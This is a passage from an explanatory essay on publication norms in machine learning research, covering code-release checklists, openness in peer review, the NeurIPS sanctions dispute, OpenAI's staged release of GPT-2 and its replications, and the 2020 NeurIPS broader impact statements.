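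This is weaker evidence against checklists than it sounds. Growth has to slow as a practice becomes nearly universal, there were only two years of data after ICML's change, and no conference served as a proper control. A checklist might also have sustained a trend that would otherwise have faded. Coakley and colleagues can more confidently rule out a large, general jump.

Describing the hardware used in experiments was the one practice that spread faster everywhere. At NeurIPS, its growth rose from 0.8 points a year to 11.7. Forms seem to change what authors report more readily than what they share. Naming a computer chip takes one sentence, while releasing code takes days of work and may mean losing a lead over rivals.

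Advice hasn't worked much better. NeurIPS's tips for releasing code asked authors to include a file listing the other software their program needs. But according to *More Rigorous Software Engineering Would Improve Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (2025), repositories from NeurIPS papers are no more likely to contain such files than those from ICML or ICLR. About 80% of repository authors also don't package their code for easy installation. Untidy code unintentionally keeps out some unskilled people who might misuse it, but it inconveniences honest users just as much.

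Skilled readers can often reproduce a paper's methods without its code. Hicsonmez and colleagues cite an experiment in which Edward Raff tried to reimplement the methods in 255 papers without looking at the authors' code. He succeeded with about 63% of them. The best predictor of success was the paper's readability, including clear details and informative pseudocode, which survey respondents felt most obliged to share. Withholding the code for a well-written paper would therefore be more likely to delay a capable person than to stop them.

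Software may be closing the gap for everyone else. *Paper2Code* presents a system that generates a program from the text of a paper, and Hicsonmez and colleagues put its success rate on a public test at roughly 45%. That result dates from 2025, and newer models may well do better. As they improve, a detailed description of a method becomes closer to a substitute for the code, so a rule that releases descriptions but restricts code protects less.

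Withholding code also makes it harder for honest researchers to reproduce results. Coakley and colleagues cite an earlier study in which researchers reproduced six of seven papers with code and data, but only five of fifteen with data alone. The sample is too small for the exact rates to mean much, but it is not surprising that papers with code were reproduced more often.

### Openness in peer review

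More recently, researchers have also shown how strongly they feel about openness in peer review and in who may submit papers. Neither issue concerns hazardous content, but anyone who proposes restrictions on publication has to deal with these attitudes.

For *ML Researchers Support Openness in Peer Review*, Rao, Payan and colleagues (2025) surveyed ICLR 2025 authors, reviewers and organizers. They received 2,385 completed responses between 26 August and 7 September 2025. They asked how much of the reviewing process a conference should make public while keeping reviewers anonymous.

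| What the conference would make public | Everything | Limited openness | Total for some openness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews | 33% (all submissions) | 56% (accepted papers; optional for rejected ones) | 89% |
| Public comments | 38% (any time after the submission deadline) | 45% (only after decisions) | 84% |

Support for publishing rejected manuscripts was much lower, at 27.1%. Respondents mainly feared that reviewers at a later conference would see the rejection and hold it against the paper. 41% ranked this as the most important effect of full openness, and about 30% said they sometimes avoid submitting to fully open conferences.

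People favoured openness in general but supported it less when it might harm their own papers, even though 72% thought that releasing rejected manuscripts would discourage worthless AI-generated submissions. Support for pre-publication review could also shrink when an author's own paper is at stake.

The survey probably overstates support for openness across the field, because Rao and colleagues recruited through ICLR, which publishes every manuscript on submission and leaves rejected ones visible. Researchers who dislike this policy can submit elsewhere, and would then have been less likely to receive the survey. Support also seems to have fallen since 2013, when about 75% of surveyed ICLR participants thought open reviewing made decisions fairer, compared with about 55% in 2025.

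ICLR makes submissions public before reviewers can examine them, which for hazardous work has the same drawback as posting preprints early. Respondents who opposed releasing rejected manuscripts mostly wanted to protect their chances at the next conference, but the policy they preferred would also give reviewers some time to catch a harmful paper.

### The dispute over sanctioned institutions

In March 2026, NeurIPS restricted submissions for a reason unrelated to their content. Its handbook, released on 23 March, said it could not accept papers from organizations under US sanctions. The handbook linked to a government search tool that covered a broader set of restrictions than NeurIPS had to follow, The Transmitter reports. The policy excluded Chinese companies such as Huawei, a former sponsor of the conference, according to The Standard's *China boycotts top AI conference after ban on papers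 from US-sanctioned entities*.

Chinese scientific societies responded within two days, according to *Top AI conference NeurIPS issues apology for following US sanctions policy*, an article in China's state-run Global Times. On 25 March, the China Computer Federation urged researchers to stop submitting papers to NeurIPS or working for it, and threatened to remove the conference from its recommended list. The Chinese Association of Automation called for a boycott the next day. On 27 March, the China Association for Science and Technology stopped accepting applications for funding to travel to the 2026 meeting and said that papers accepted there would not count as representative work in its evaluations.

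NeurIPS backed down later that day. It announced that the restrictions applied only to the Specially Designated Nationals list, a US register of people and organizations that Americans generally may not do business with, the journalist Eduardo Baptista reported. NeurIPS apologised and blamed a miscommunication with its lawyers. The timing suggests that the boycotts at least hurried the decision, though complaints alone might have been enough to get the link corrected if it was an honest mistake.

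The societies had leverage because they could withdraw papers, reviewers and official recognition, all of which the conference needs. They objected to the exclusion of institutions on political grounds. A rule against dangerous methods would not have to single out any country or employer, but it could meet similar resistance if researchers suspected that it would be applied more strictly to some groups than to others. The corrected handbook still restricts who can publish. NeurIPS excludes anyone on the narrower list, and describes this policy as consistent with its own past practice and that of other international conferences.

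## The staged release of GPT-2

On 14 February 2019, OpenAI, then a small research company, announced GPT-2, a language model that could write a page or more of fluent English, but declined to release the full version. It released increasingly large versions over the next nine months, ending with the full model in November. By then, several other groups had built their own copies, and two students had put theirs online. GPT-2 gave the researchers in the 2019 survey a real example of a restriction to debate.

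### What GPT-2 did and what OpenAI withheld

GPT-2 is a language model, a system that predicts the next word of a text from the words before it. It writes by repeatedly predicting a word and adding it to the text. According to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the full version has 1.5 billion parameters, or weights, and was trained on 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages. OpenAI chose pages that users of the discussion site Reddit had linked to and other users had approved of. GPT-2 has more than ten times as many parameters as OpenAI's previous model, GPT, and was trained on more than ten times as much data.

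Researchers often measure language models by perplexity. If a model gives probability pᵢ to the word that actually comes next at position i, its perplexity over N words is exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ). A perplexity of 10 means the model was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words. On LAMBADA, a test in which the right word depends on a long passage, GPT-2 scored 8.6, compared with the previous record of 99 and human scores between 1 and 2. Its advantage on other tests was smaller, and in translation and summarising it fell well short of specialised systems. About half of its samples on familiar topics such as Brexit were reasonable. The model also sometimes described impossible events, such as fires burning under water.

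OpenAI published a technical paper, a small version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, and the code for generating text. It withheld the full model's weights, the training data and the training code because it worried that people would use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others, and mass-produce abusive posts, spam and phishing messages.

In its announcement, OpenAI called the decision to withhold the full model an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. It acknowledged that some researchers could reproduce the model, but hoped to limit how many organizations did so at first and to give the field more time to discuss what such systems might do. It promised to discuss the strategy again in six months, but set no date for releasing the full model.

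### The larger versions

In May, OpenAI announced that it would release the model in stages and share the two largest versions privately with selected partners. The table uses OpenAI's later parameter counts. OpenAI originally listed the three smaller versions at 117, 345 and 762 million parameters.

| Date in 2019 | Parameters | Share of full size | Also released |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million | 8% | Technical paper, code for generating text |
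| May | 355 million | 23% | Samples of text from all four sizes, part of the training data |
| August | 774 million | 50% | Report on the release, model contract for sharing with partners |
| 5 November | 1,558 million | 100% | A detector for GPT-2's text |

OpenAI gave two main reasons for releasing the 355-million-parameter version in May. It thought this version was much less open to misuse than the full model, and it believed many groups could already train a similar one. It also considered how easily people could produce coherent text with each size, how much demand there was for good uses, and whether anyone was misusing the versions already available.

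Four institutions studied the models as OpenAI's partners. Cornell University tested whether readers believed the text, and the Middlebury Institute of International Studies examined how extremists might use it. The University of Oregon looked at bias, and the University of Texas at Austin studied how well software could detect the text. In August, OpenAI reported that 72% of one group of Cornell's readers had found GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real articles from the New York Times. A person had selected some of the samples the readers saw, so the result shows what a propagandist could do with the model's help and overstates how convincing its unselected text was.

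Cornell also asked readers to rate the text's credibility out of 10. The averages were 6.07 for the 355-million version, 6.72 for the 774-million version and 6.91 for the full model. OpenAI said that the small size of the last increase made it more inclined to release the full model. This is reasonable, but a developer who compares each version only with the one before could release a very capable model without taking a step that looked large.

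Middlebury's researchers got GPT-2 to produce propaganda for white supremacy, jihadist Islamism, Marxism and anarchism by fine-tuning it, or training it further on selected texts. OpenAI's detector recognised the full model's text about 95% of the time, which the company considered too low for the detector to be used alone. In August, OpenAI had estimated that a practical system would need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate.

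Suppose, for example, that 1,000 of 100,000 posts on a website are machine-written, and that a detector correctly classifies 95% of each kind. It would flag 950 machine-written posts and 4,950 human ones, so 84% of the flagged posts would be human-written. At 99.9% accuracy, it would flag 999 machine-written posts and only 99 human ones.

OpenAI also watched for misuse of the versions it had released. By November it had seen some talk of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no code, instructions or actual cases. It called this "no strong evidence of misuse so far" and admitted that it could not be aware of every threat. The finding does not show whether the delay worked, because we would expect little misuse if the danger had been small all along or if the smaller models were too weak to be worth misusing.

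### Complaints about publicity

The people who argued publicly about GPT-2 felt strongly enough to write or to answer a reporter, so their views are not a representative sample of the field. Lowe (2019), for example, wrote in *OpenAI’s GPT-2* that he had started a blog just to discuss the affair. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, recalled in a review of 2019 that many machine learning researchers saw the announcement as a deliberate attempt to create hype, while people in AI policy mostly welcomed it.

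The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, complained that OpenAI had let a few journalists try the full model before the announcement but refused access to academics, which led to headlines about a robot apocalypse. The EFF also objected that OpenAI had published only a list of general risks, without a rigorous assessment. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the gradual release but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted" (*OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI*, 2019).

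Eric Zelikman, a Stanford student, defended OpenAI in The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* (2019), a reply to the essay *Dear OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*. He pointed to the LAMBADA score as evidence that GPT-2 was a real advance in writing long passages. He argued that most of the technical criticism was that the design was not new and that the improvement came from more data and computing power. That is a fair complaint about a scientific paper, but it has little to do with misuse, since spammers can use a model whether or not its design is original.

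The EFF's complaint about evidence is harder to answer. OpenAI announced the danger in February, months before its partners' results on readers and extremists came out. It could have arranged those studies first and published them with the announcement. Zelikman thought the attention to GPT-2 was useful because a fairly harmless case would let the field work out its expectations before a dangerous one arrived. But if a much-publicised danger does not appear, people may be slower to believe the next warning.

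Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group fast.ai, had told The Verge that such technology could fill Twitter, email and the web with plausible prose that would drown out everyone else. A day after the announcement, in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), he set out a case for releasing the model because he felt that side had received little thoughtful input, but he added that he was not ready to say whether OpenAI should have released it.

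### Replication

The most practical objection was that other people could build the same model. OpenAI had conceded this from the start, and even Zelikman expected a copy to be online within a few months, though it took about six months for one to appear.

Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich who had taught himself machine learning in his free time, was nearly the first to release a replication of the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2. He had no funding, and in *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* (2019) he describes spending about 200 hours and €600–800 of his own money. Google's programme of free computing for researchers provided the expensive part, about a week on a large cluster of its specialised chips. Leahy said he would release his model on 1 July unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to.

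Leahy announced on 13 June that he would keep the model private, after discussions with OpenAI and others. Crootof, writing in Lawfare, describes this as withholding a replica of GPT-2 to help establish norms of responsible release, which overstates what Leahy gave up. In an *Addendum* published the same day, Leahy reported that tests done with OpenAI's help showed that his copy was far weaker than GPT-2. Its perplexity on LAMBADA was 109, worse than the record GPT-2 had broken, and he doubted that it was as dangerous as even the smallest version OpenAI had released. He still thought that someone might use it as a shortcut to a better model, and that releasing it would undermine his message.

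Two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, replicated GPT-2 in August, although neither had worked on language models before. *OpenGPT-2* (2019), which they wrote with colleagues, reports perplexities similar to GPT-2's on most tests. It puts the computing cost at about $50,000 at cloud prices and notes that slower methods would be cheaper. The team released the weights, partly to show that withholding the original was futile.

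| Group | When | Computing | Quality | Released the full-size model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leahy | June 2019 | Mostly free from Google; €600–800 of his own | Far weaker than GPT-2 | No |
| Gokaslan and Cohen | August 2019 | Worth about $50,000; free from Google | Similar on most tests | Yes |
| More than five groups that spoke to OpenAI | By August 2019 | Not published | Replicas, according to OpenAI | None by the time of OpenAI's August report |

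Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, told MIT Technology Review that staged release had not been particularly useful for GPT-2 because the work was so easy to replicate. Four years later, AVID's *GPT-2 Model Replication* (2023), an entry in a database of AI vulnerabilities, treated the Brown copy as proof that a malicious person with enough skill and computing power could have done the same.

The condition about skill and computing power matters because Google paid for the computing in both student projects, and a spammer would have had to pay the $50,000. Gokaslan and Cohen also adapted published code from Grover, a similar model built by researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute, and used a text encoder that OpenAI had released with its small models. How hard it is to copy a withheld model therefore depends partly on what other organizations publish and whom they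 supply with computing. In *Artefacts of Intelligence*, a thesis with a chapter on GPT-2, Shevlane argues that staged release depends on coordination within the AI community, and discusses the free computing as part of the problem.

Several groups followed OpenAI's example. The Grover team initially gave its largest model only to researchers who asked for it by email, and made it public some months later. Hugging Face decided not to release a large GPT-2 model, and AI21 Labs released its text generator only in a size that matched the available versions of GPT-2 and Grover. Others did the opposite. Richard Socher, chief scientist at Salesforce, first criticised OpenAI, arguing that such models were not dangerous. When his own team published one in full, he argued that the dangers were a reason for openness.

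OpenAI had not released GPT-2's training data, so Gokaslan and Cohen had to build a substitute for their Brown project. They made this dataset, OpenWebText, public, and in 2023 people were still downloading it almost 500,000 times a month, according to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023).

### What a delay can buy

Ovadya and Whittlestone's point that a temporary delay can help still holds when everyone expects a copy to appear. Suppose that misuse does harm h each month until people have defences, which take m months to build. If the developer releases the model at once, the total harm is hm. If the developer keeps it private for d months and work on the defences continues at the same speed, the harm falls by hd, to h(m − d). Replication limits d, which was about six months for GPT-2, but does not reduce it to zero.

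Withholding the model may also slow the people building the defences. If it delays them by s months, the saving falls to h(d − s), and becomes a loss when s is greater than d. Cohen made roughly this argument to MIT Technology Review, saying that withholding GPT-2 did more to slow research on countermeasures than to slow replication, because large language models were the best tools for spotting text that the same models had written.

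OpenAI's detector is some evidence against him. OpenAI built it by fine-tuning another language model, RoBERTa, to distinguish GPT-2's text from human text. That requires many samples of GPT-2's output but not its weights, and OpenAI had published about 250,000 samples for each version and setting in May. An outside group could have built a similar detector six months before the full release. But the detector's accuracy depended heavily on how the text was generated, and testing fine-tuned versions of the model or generation methods that OpenAI had not tried required the model itself. So s was probably well below six months for basic detection and higher for more realistic attacks.

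Withholding the full GPT-2 model also kept academics from using it for work unrelated to misuse. The EFF noted that Google had released its language model BERT in full less than half a year earlier, and that a wave of new research had followed. It proposed that OpenAI at least give academic researchers the full model. Zelikman suggested similar access under contracts specifying the research each institution would do. OpenAI's partnerships were a limited version of this managed access. They addressed the complaint that nobody outside OpenAI could study the risks, but left out most of the academics the EFF had in mind.

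The EFF also argued that no finite delay would reduce the danger, since powerful institutions would soon have their own models while the public understood the risks less well. That seems too strong, because others might misuse a model too, and a delay can keep it from people who cannot afford to build one. But OpenAI found no cases of misuse of GPT-2, so the delay probably prevented little harm. Its main benefits were the studies of readers and detection, and the experience of running a staged release.

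### Who should decide

The EFF doubted that any organization could objectively assess the ethical effects of its own work, and wanted independent researchers to reach some agreement before such decisions were made. It also worried that if a respected laboratory could withhold a model and be praised for caution, other laboratories would face less social pressure to publish. Private laboratories already have commercial reasons to withhold data and code, and a culture of openness pushes them to publish anyway.

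OpenAI had asked some outsiders for advice. Its February post thanks several people for comments on drafts, including Crootof and Allan Dafoe, an Oxford researcher in AI governance, who both later wrote about the case. But OpenAI chose whom to ask and made the decision itself, and the EFF had wanted wider agreement.

Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, replied to this kind of criticism in MIT Technology Review. He said the field would need many precedents for handling high-stakes research, and that if it had none, somebody would have to create them. Peter Eckersley, research director of the Partnership on AI, which includes OpenAI as a member, agreed that the release had been a useful experiment. Huyen thought it had achieved little for GPT-2 but still expected it to set a useful precedent.

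Clark's argument justifies trying something, but it doesn't show that the company that built the model should also judge the result. OpenAI set the schedule, chose the partners, looked for misuse and decided when the evidence was good enough. The question of whether a developer should judge its own release decisions has come up again with the models that AI companies restricted in 2025 and 2026.

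### When publishing helps attackers more than defenders

OpenAI had called its decision an experiment in "responsible disclosure", the computer security term for telling a software vendor about a flaw before telling the public. The EFF called the analogy useless because fake news has no vendor to notify and no patch to wait for. OpenAI's critics also used the analogy to argue against the delay. In an interview with Toby Shevlane and Dafoe, Gokaslan objected to waiting several months because software flaws often stay secret for only about a month.

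Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) argue in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* that both sides had borrowed too much from computer security. They ask whether publishing a piece of research does more to help people cause harm or to help others prevent it. The answer depends first on what attackers would know anyway. Publication helps attackers little if they could make the discovery themselves, or if they could not use the research even after reading it. It most helps those in a "Goldilocks zone", who have enough skill to apply the work but not enough to have done it themselves.

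Different parts of a publication help different people. A new idea is most useful to experts who were close to having it themselves, while code and weights are more useful to everyone else. OpenAI published the paper on GPT-2 but withheld the weights, which mostly held back people who lacked the money or skill to reproduce them and would have made little difference to a government with its own laboratory.

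How much disclosure helps defenders also depends on whether a good defence exists and how hard it is to put into use. Programmers can often fix a software flaw within weeks. The fix removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates can deliver it to millions of computers. Attackers are also fairly likely to find the flaw themselves. These conditions favour telling the public about a flaw once the software's maker has had time to prepare a fix.

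Shevlane and Dafoe contrast this with the case of a computer security researcher who, in 2003, published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to give up master keys, which meant replacing locks by hand all over the world. Locksmiths accused him of being irresponsible. Nuclear research is a more extreme case, because the design of a centrifuge for enriching uranium helps a country make a bomb but doesn't help anyone build a better shelter.

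They argue that many misuses of AI are closer to the locks than to software, because these misuses exploit habits that people cannot easily give up. In one fraud, criminals imitated a chief executive's voice over the telephone. People recognise each other by voice, and nobody can send out an update to change that. Software might detect the fake, but a phone company would have to monitor calls to use it, and would sometimes flag genuine calls. Attackers can also train their systems to get past a detector. When the Grover team removed the articles that its detector caught, the remaining ones were harder to detect until the detector had trained on many of them.

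Shevlane and Dafoe also doubt that the defenders need much help. When the target is a large platform such as Facebook, the company's many AI researchers would probably make the discovery without the paper. They tentatively conclude that publishing AI research harms security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. They deliberately leave the other benefits of publishing, such as scientific progress and economic growth, out of their framework, so a paper could fail their test and still be worth publishing.

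The argument fits some fears about GPT-2 better than others. Email providers can update a spam filter for everyone at once, much as a software company distributes a patch. A reader judging whether a news article is real has no such help, and may come to distrust true articles as well. The point about large platforms also hardly applies to university researchers and journalists, who would gain more from publication.

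Shevlane and Dafoe's most contentious advice is that researchers should ignore the chance that another researcher will publish the same discovery, even though they should count the chance that an attacker will make it independently. Researchers should instead ask what decision they would want the whole field to make, because otherwise every group could justify publishing on the grounds that another group would. Gokaslan and Cohen, two students with free computing, rebuilt GPT-2 and released their model. On this view, their success is evidence about what attackers could do, but their release is not an argument against OpenAI's restraint.

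That is a good way to design a norm, but a poor way to predict what one developer's restraint will achieve, because any other group with a copy can make the model public. Suppose that six groups have a copy and that each independently has a 90% chance of keeping it private. The chance that at least one releases it is 1 − 0.9⁶, or about 47%. OpenAI knew of more than five groups with a replica. It also said that coordinating with them was hard because discussing unreleased work meant revealing company secrets and nobody knew whom to contact.

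### Recommendations and later judgements

The Partnership on AI held a dinner with OpenAI to discuss publication norms in the spring of 2019, while the release was still under way, and later started a project to develop them. In 2021 it published six recommendations for researchers, research leaders, and conferences and journals. It wanted research leaders to consider a project's possible consequences earlier, and conferences to set up a separate review process for risky papers. These proposals are closer to the pre-publication review in the 2019 survey than to OpenAI's restriction, since a laboratory could follow all of them and still release every model.

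Opinions of the episode have stayed mixed. CSET acknowledged at the end of 2019 that the field had not agreed on firm norms and that GPT-2 was perhaps not especially risky, but it considered the discussion a step in the right direction. Since then, the cost of training small language models has fallen sharply. *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20* (Willison, 2024) describes how Andrej Karpathy trained a model the size of the smallest GPT-2, the version OpenAI had released on the first day. His $20 is not comparable with the Brown students' estimate of $50,000, which was for the full model.

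Clark, who has since moved to Anthropic, became more doubtful. Willison (2024), in *GPT-2 five years later*, quotes an essay in which Clark compares the decision to a trade in a financial market, where someone can correctly predict what will happen but still be very unlikely to get the timing right. Clark considers this a serious problem for anyone who uses imagined future risks to justify present policy. He also calls policy a ratchet because governments rarely give back powers they have gained. Ovadya and Whittlestone had used the same term for access to models. But according to Willison, Clark still supports the 2019 post's recommendation that governments monitor the capabilities and effects of AI more systematically.

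## The NeurIPS broader impact statement

In 2020, NeurIPS began requiring everyone who submitted a paper to include a statement on the good and bad effects the work might have on society. The requirement affected thousands of researchers, whereas OpenAI had made its decision about GPT-2 by itself and for one model. NeurIPS dropped the separate statement a year later but kept the ethics review it had introduced alongside it.

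### From a blog post to a rule

The requirement goes back to a blog post from March 2018. *It's Time to Do Something*, by Hecht and eleven co-authors (2018), proposed that peer reviewers should make computer scientists discuss the harm their work might do as well as the good. They thought computing researchers usually described their own work too favourably, and they expected the change to encourage research and policy that would reduce the harm.

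According to Analytics India Magazine, Hecht told Nature that a journal should reject a paper if its authors had not considered how people might use the technology. But he did not want reviewers to judge papers by their effects on society, so under his proposal an author who honestly described an alarming consequence could still publish.

In its *Call For Papers* (2020), NeurIPS required a statement of each paper's potential broader impact, "including its ethical aspects and future societal consequences", and told authors to discuss both positive and negative outcomes. The template's four suggested topics were who might benefit, who might be worse off, what would happen if the system failed, and whether the method relied on biases in the data. The statement didn't count towards the eight-page limit.

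NeurIPS (2020) told authors they could write that the discussion was not applicable if their work was very theoretical or too general to have a particular application. It referred other authors to Hecht's proposal and to a guide from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group then based in Oxford.

Other fields already had similar requirements. Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues (2021), in *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements*, compare the NeurIPS statement with three of them:

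| Requirement | Research covered | Effects considered | Good or bad effects | When |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS statement | All but very theoretical work | The research and its later uses | Both | After the research |
| Institutional review boards, which approve studies of people | Research on human subjects | The research itself | Both | Before the research |
| Some other computer science conferences | Varies | The research itself | Both | After the research |
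| Funding bodies | All | The research and its later uses | Mainly good | Before the research |

The NeurIPS statement covered more kinds of research and harm than a review board does, but researchers wrote it much later, after they had chosen the project and finished most of the work. Writing about the project's effects could still influence how they presented the results and whether they released the code, but it was too late to steer them towards a safer project.

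### What reviewers could do

NeurIPS's *Reviewer Guidelines* (2020) asked separately whether the authors had adequately addressed the broader impact of their work and whether the paper raised ethical concerns. Reviewers were to leave their answer about ethical concerns out of the paper's overall score.

NeurIPS promised not to reject a paper solely because of its broader impact statement. But its call for papers allowed it to reject a paper on ethical grounds, whatever its scientific quality, for example if the method reinforced unfair bias or its main purpose was to injure people. *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation* (2022) reports that NeurIPS could not reject a paper solely on ethical grounds in 2020. That conflicts with the call for papers, and may come from confusing the rule on impact statements with the rule on unethical papers.

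If a reviewer flagged a paper and the area chair overseeing its reviews agreed, the paper went to reviewers with expertise in both ethics and machine learning. The computer scientist Michael Littman said NeurIPS would accept such a paper only if these reviewers also approved it, according to VentureBeat's *NeurIPS requires AI researchers to account for societal impact* (2020).

Prunkl and colleagues report that, in practice, NeurIPS sent its ethics advisers only flagged papers that also had strong technical reviews. Of the 9,467 submissions that year, the advisers received 13. NeurIPS rejected four of these and accepted seven on condition that the authors revise the broader impact statement or remove problematic datasets. Screening out technically weak papers first saved the advisers' time, but researchers whose papers were screened out got no expert advice before submitting them elsewhere.

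Even four rejections caused an argument. *Scientific conferences in the business of policing the perceived ethics of technical papers*, a news story reposted on a blog in December 2020, quotes a researcher who found the rejections alarming and asked how NeurIPS would guard against ideological bias. Rumman Chowdhury, who had led responsible AI work at the consulting firm Accenture, answered that people like this researcher lacked the humility to admit they had no skills in qualitative work. That may be a fair point about expertise, but it doesn't answer the question about bias, because experts can be biased too.

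Other computer science conferences had found such decisions difficult. In 2015, SIGCOMM, a conference on computer networks, received a paper by researchers who had measured internet censorship through thousands of people's browsers without asking them. After a long debate, the organizers published the paper with a note on the first page about its ethical problems. Prunkl and colleagues take this as a warning that ethics review works badly when a field hasn't yet agreed on its norms.

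### What authors thought of the requirement

The main survey of authors' reactions has a small and self-selected sample. Abuhamad and Rheault (2020), in *Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time*, analysed 50 responses to a questionnaire they publicised on social media and in researchers' email lists and chat groups. Only 37 respondents had submitted a paper to NeurIPS. Anyone could respond, and people with strong feelings about the requirement had the most reason to take part.

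The respondents also seem to have been unusually successful. Most of those who spent less than an hour on their statement had papers accepted, while NeurIPS accepted only about one in five submissions that year. Some may have submitted several papers, which would explain part of the difference.

Of the 37 submitters, 31 (84%) wrote the statement with their co-authors and without outside help. Most spent less than two hours on it, and just under half spent less than one. More than 75% believed that the statement did not influence the decision on their paper, and almost 90% thought it was unclear how reviewers would assess it. Even so, 43% were confident that their own statement met the requirement.

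Nearly half of the submitters therefore fell short of the 2019 survey's definition of pre-publication review, which required at least an hour of discussion. Abuhamad and Rheault do not report whether writing a statement led anyone to change or withhold part of a paper.

Respondents opposed framing the requirement as "broader impact" by 56% to 44%. If all 50 people answered, that is 28 to 22, and three people switching sides would have made it a tie. The result does not show that most respondents opposed the requirement itself, since a researcher could believe that authors should discuss harm and still find "broader impact" too vague.

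### Four complaints

Some theorists thought their research was too far from any application for the exercise to make sense. NeurIPS had allowed for this by letting them write "not applicable". Theorists in the survey split evenly over the framing, so they were no more hostile to it than the others. The exemption may have been too broad, because it also covered general methods with no particular application. A faster way to train any model could help with many harmful uses because it is general.

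Others did not feel "qualified to address the broader impact of [their] work". Prunkl and colleagues partly sympathize. They point out that nobody would expect an ethicist to judge whether a computational method was feasible, and they worry that asking computer scientists to predict social consequences could make ethics look easy. But they argue that researchers are well placed to identify a method's technical limits and likely applications.

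In a British funding experiment, nanoscientists applying for a grant had to list the risks of their projects, including risks to society. Most wrote about minor matters such as laboratory safety, and none discussed future effects on society. Some later said that they had felt out of their depth. Those who did consider larger effects had brought in specialists from other disciplines, which only a few of the NeurIPS submitters in the survey did. This suggests that authors who complain that they lack expertise should be offered help rather than excused from writing a statement. In the survey, 92% of respondents said that examples of statements would have helped them most.

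One respondent called the requirement "one more burden" for overworked researchers. If one person had spent two hours on each submission, the total would have been about 19,000 hours, which is a lot for a conference but very little compared with the time spent on the research. That time is harder to justify if nobody uses the statements, and an author who believed that reviewers would ignore them had little reason to spend an afternoon writing one.

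The most mocking complaint was that the statements were speculation. "If I liked writing fiction I would be writing novels", one respondent wrote. But authors already speculate when they explain how their work might improve medicine or save energy, and Hecht's proposal was partly a response to this habit. Asking for possible harms too makes the speculation less one-sided.

That reply works better for some papers than others. It is easy to foresee that the police might use a better face recognition system for surveillance. For a new result about optimization, guesses about harm and benefit may be equally worthless, and Prunkl and colleagues acknowledge that even specialists struggle to foresee how people will use general techniques.

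Supporters mostly valued thinking about consequences. One wrote that the requirement "forces researchers to reflect on the impact of their research". Prunkl and colleagues add that the statements could alert policymakers to problems earlier and show where researchers agree about risks. They also warn that if authors leave out the most serious risks, readers may wrongly assume that a paper with an ethics section has no risks beyond those it lists.

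### What authors wrote

*AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) collected the statements from all 1,898 papers in the 2020 proceedings. Ashurst had helped write the guide that NeurIPS recommended to authors. The collection leaves out rejected papers, including any rejected on ethical grounds.

By their count, the authors of 185 papers (10%) opted out, usually by writing that a statement was not applicable. This required some judgement. They found 74 short statements ambiguous and counted 45 of them as opting out, so a stricter or looser reading would give a figure between 7% and 11%. The field of research made a large difference:

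| Subject area | Opted out | Average length in words |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | 25% | 117 |
| Optimization | 24% | 118 |
| Applications | 2% | 203 |
| Social aspects of machine learning | 1% | 211 |
| All papers | 10% | 169 |

Three quarters of the theory papers included a statement of some kind, even though NeurIPS allowed authors to write "not applicable" instead. Authors may have taken the task seriously, or they may have thought a paragraph was safer with reviewers. The counts do not distinguish between these motives. Half of all statements had 138 words or fewer, about the length of a short abstract.

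Statements averaged 182 words in papers whose authors all worked in the United States and 135 words in papers whose authors all worked in China. Ashurst and colleagues suggest that attitudes to AI ethics may differ between the two countries, but also note that many authors in China were writing in a second language. Length is a poor measure of thought, since a long statement can leave out every difficult question.

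To compare how much authors wrote about good and bad effects, Ashurst and colleagues counted synonyms for four words:

| Synonyms for | Statements with at least one | Average uses per statement |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 90% | 4.6 |
| Negative | 80% | 3.6 |
| Strength | 60% | 1.3 |
| Limitation | 37% | 0.6 |

Authors tended to write more about benefits, though the difference is smaller than readers might expect. Ashurst and colleagues acknowledge that the measure is crude. An author who says that a method could help doctors describes a benefit without using any word for "positive", so the table probably understates the imbalance.

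About 380 statements contained no synonym for "negative", and at most 185 of these came from papers that opted out. At least one in nine statements from papers that didn't opt out therefore contained no such word, although NeurIPS had told authors to discuss negative outcomes.

In a separate analysis, Priyanka Nanayakkara and colleagues read 300 of the statements. Some authors left out negative effects altogether or said there were none. Ashurst and colleagues report that bias came up in 24% of the statements in that sample, reliability in 21%, privacy in 19%, the environment in 10% and effects on jobs in 6%.

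Deliberate misuse seems to have been a less common concern. The word "malicious" appears 113 times in the whole collection, so at most 6% of statements can contain it, though authors may have described misuse in other terms. Authors wrote more about systems that are unfair, break down or expose private information. Better data and testing can reduce most of these harms, while keeping a paper or its code private would do little. A researcher could therefore write a thoughtful statement without considering whether to publish.

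### The longest statement

The longest statement, in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, is 4,337 words, more than 30 times the median length. In that paper, OpenAI described GPT-3, a much larger successor to GPT-2. Ashurst and colleagues single out the statement for its detailed treatment of misuse, fairness and energy use.

OpenAI's researchers begin with benefits, such as help with writing and programming, and then discuss deliberate misuse, including spam, phishing and fraudulent academic essays. They consider which groups would have the skill and motive to misuse a language model in these ways. To assess fairness, they tested how the model associates gender, race and religion with other words. For example, for 83% of the 388 occupations tested, the model was more likely to continue a sentence about the occupation with a word for a man than with one for a woman. A shorter passage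 covers the energy needed to train and run the model.

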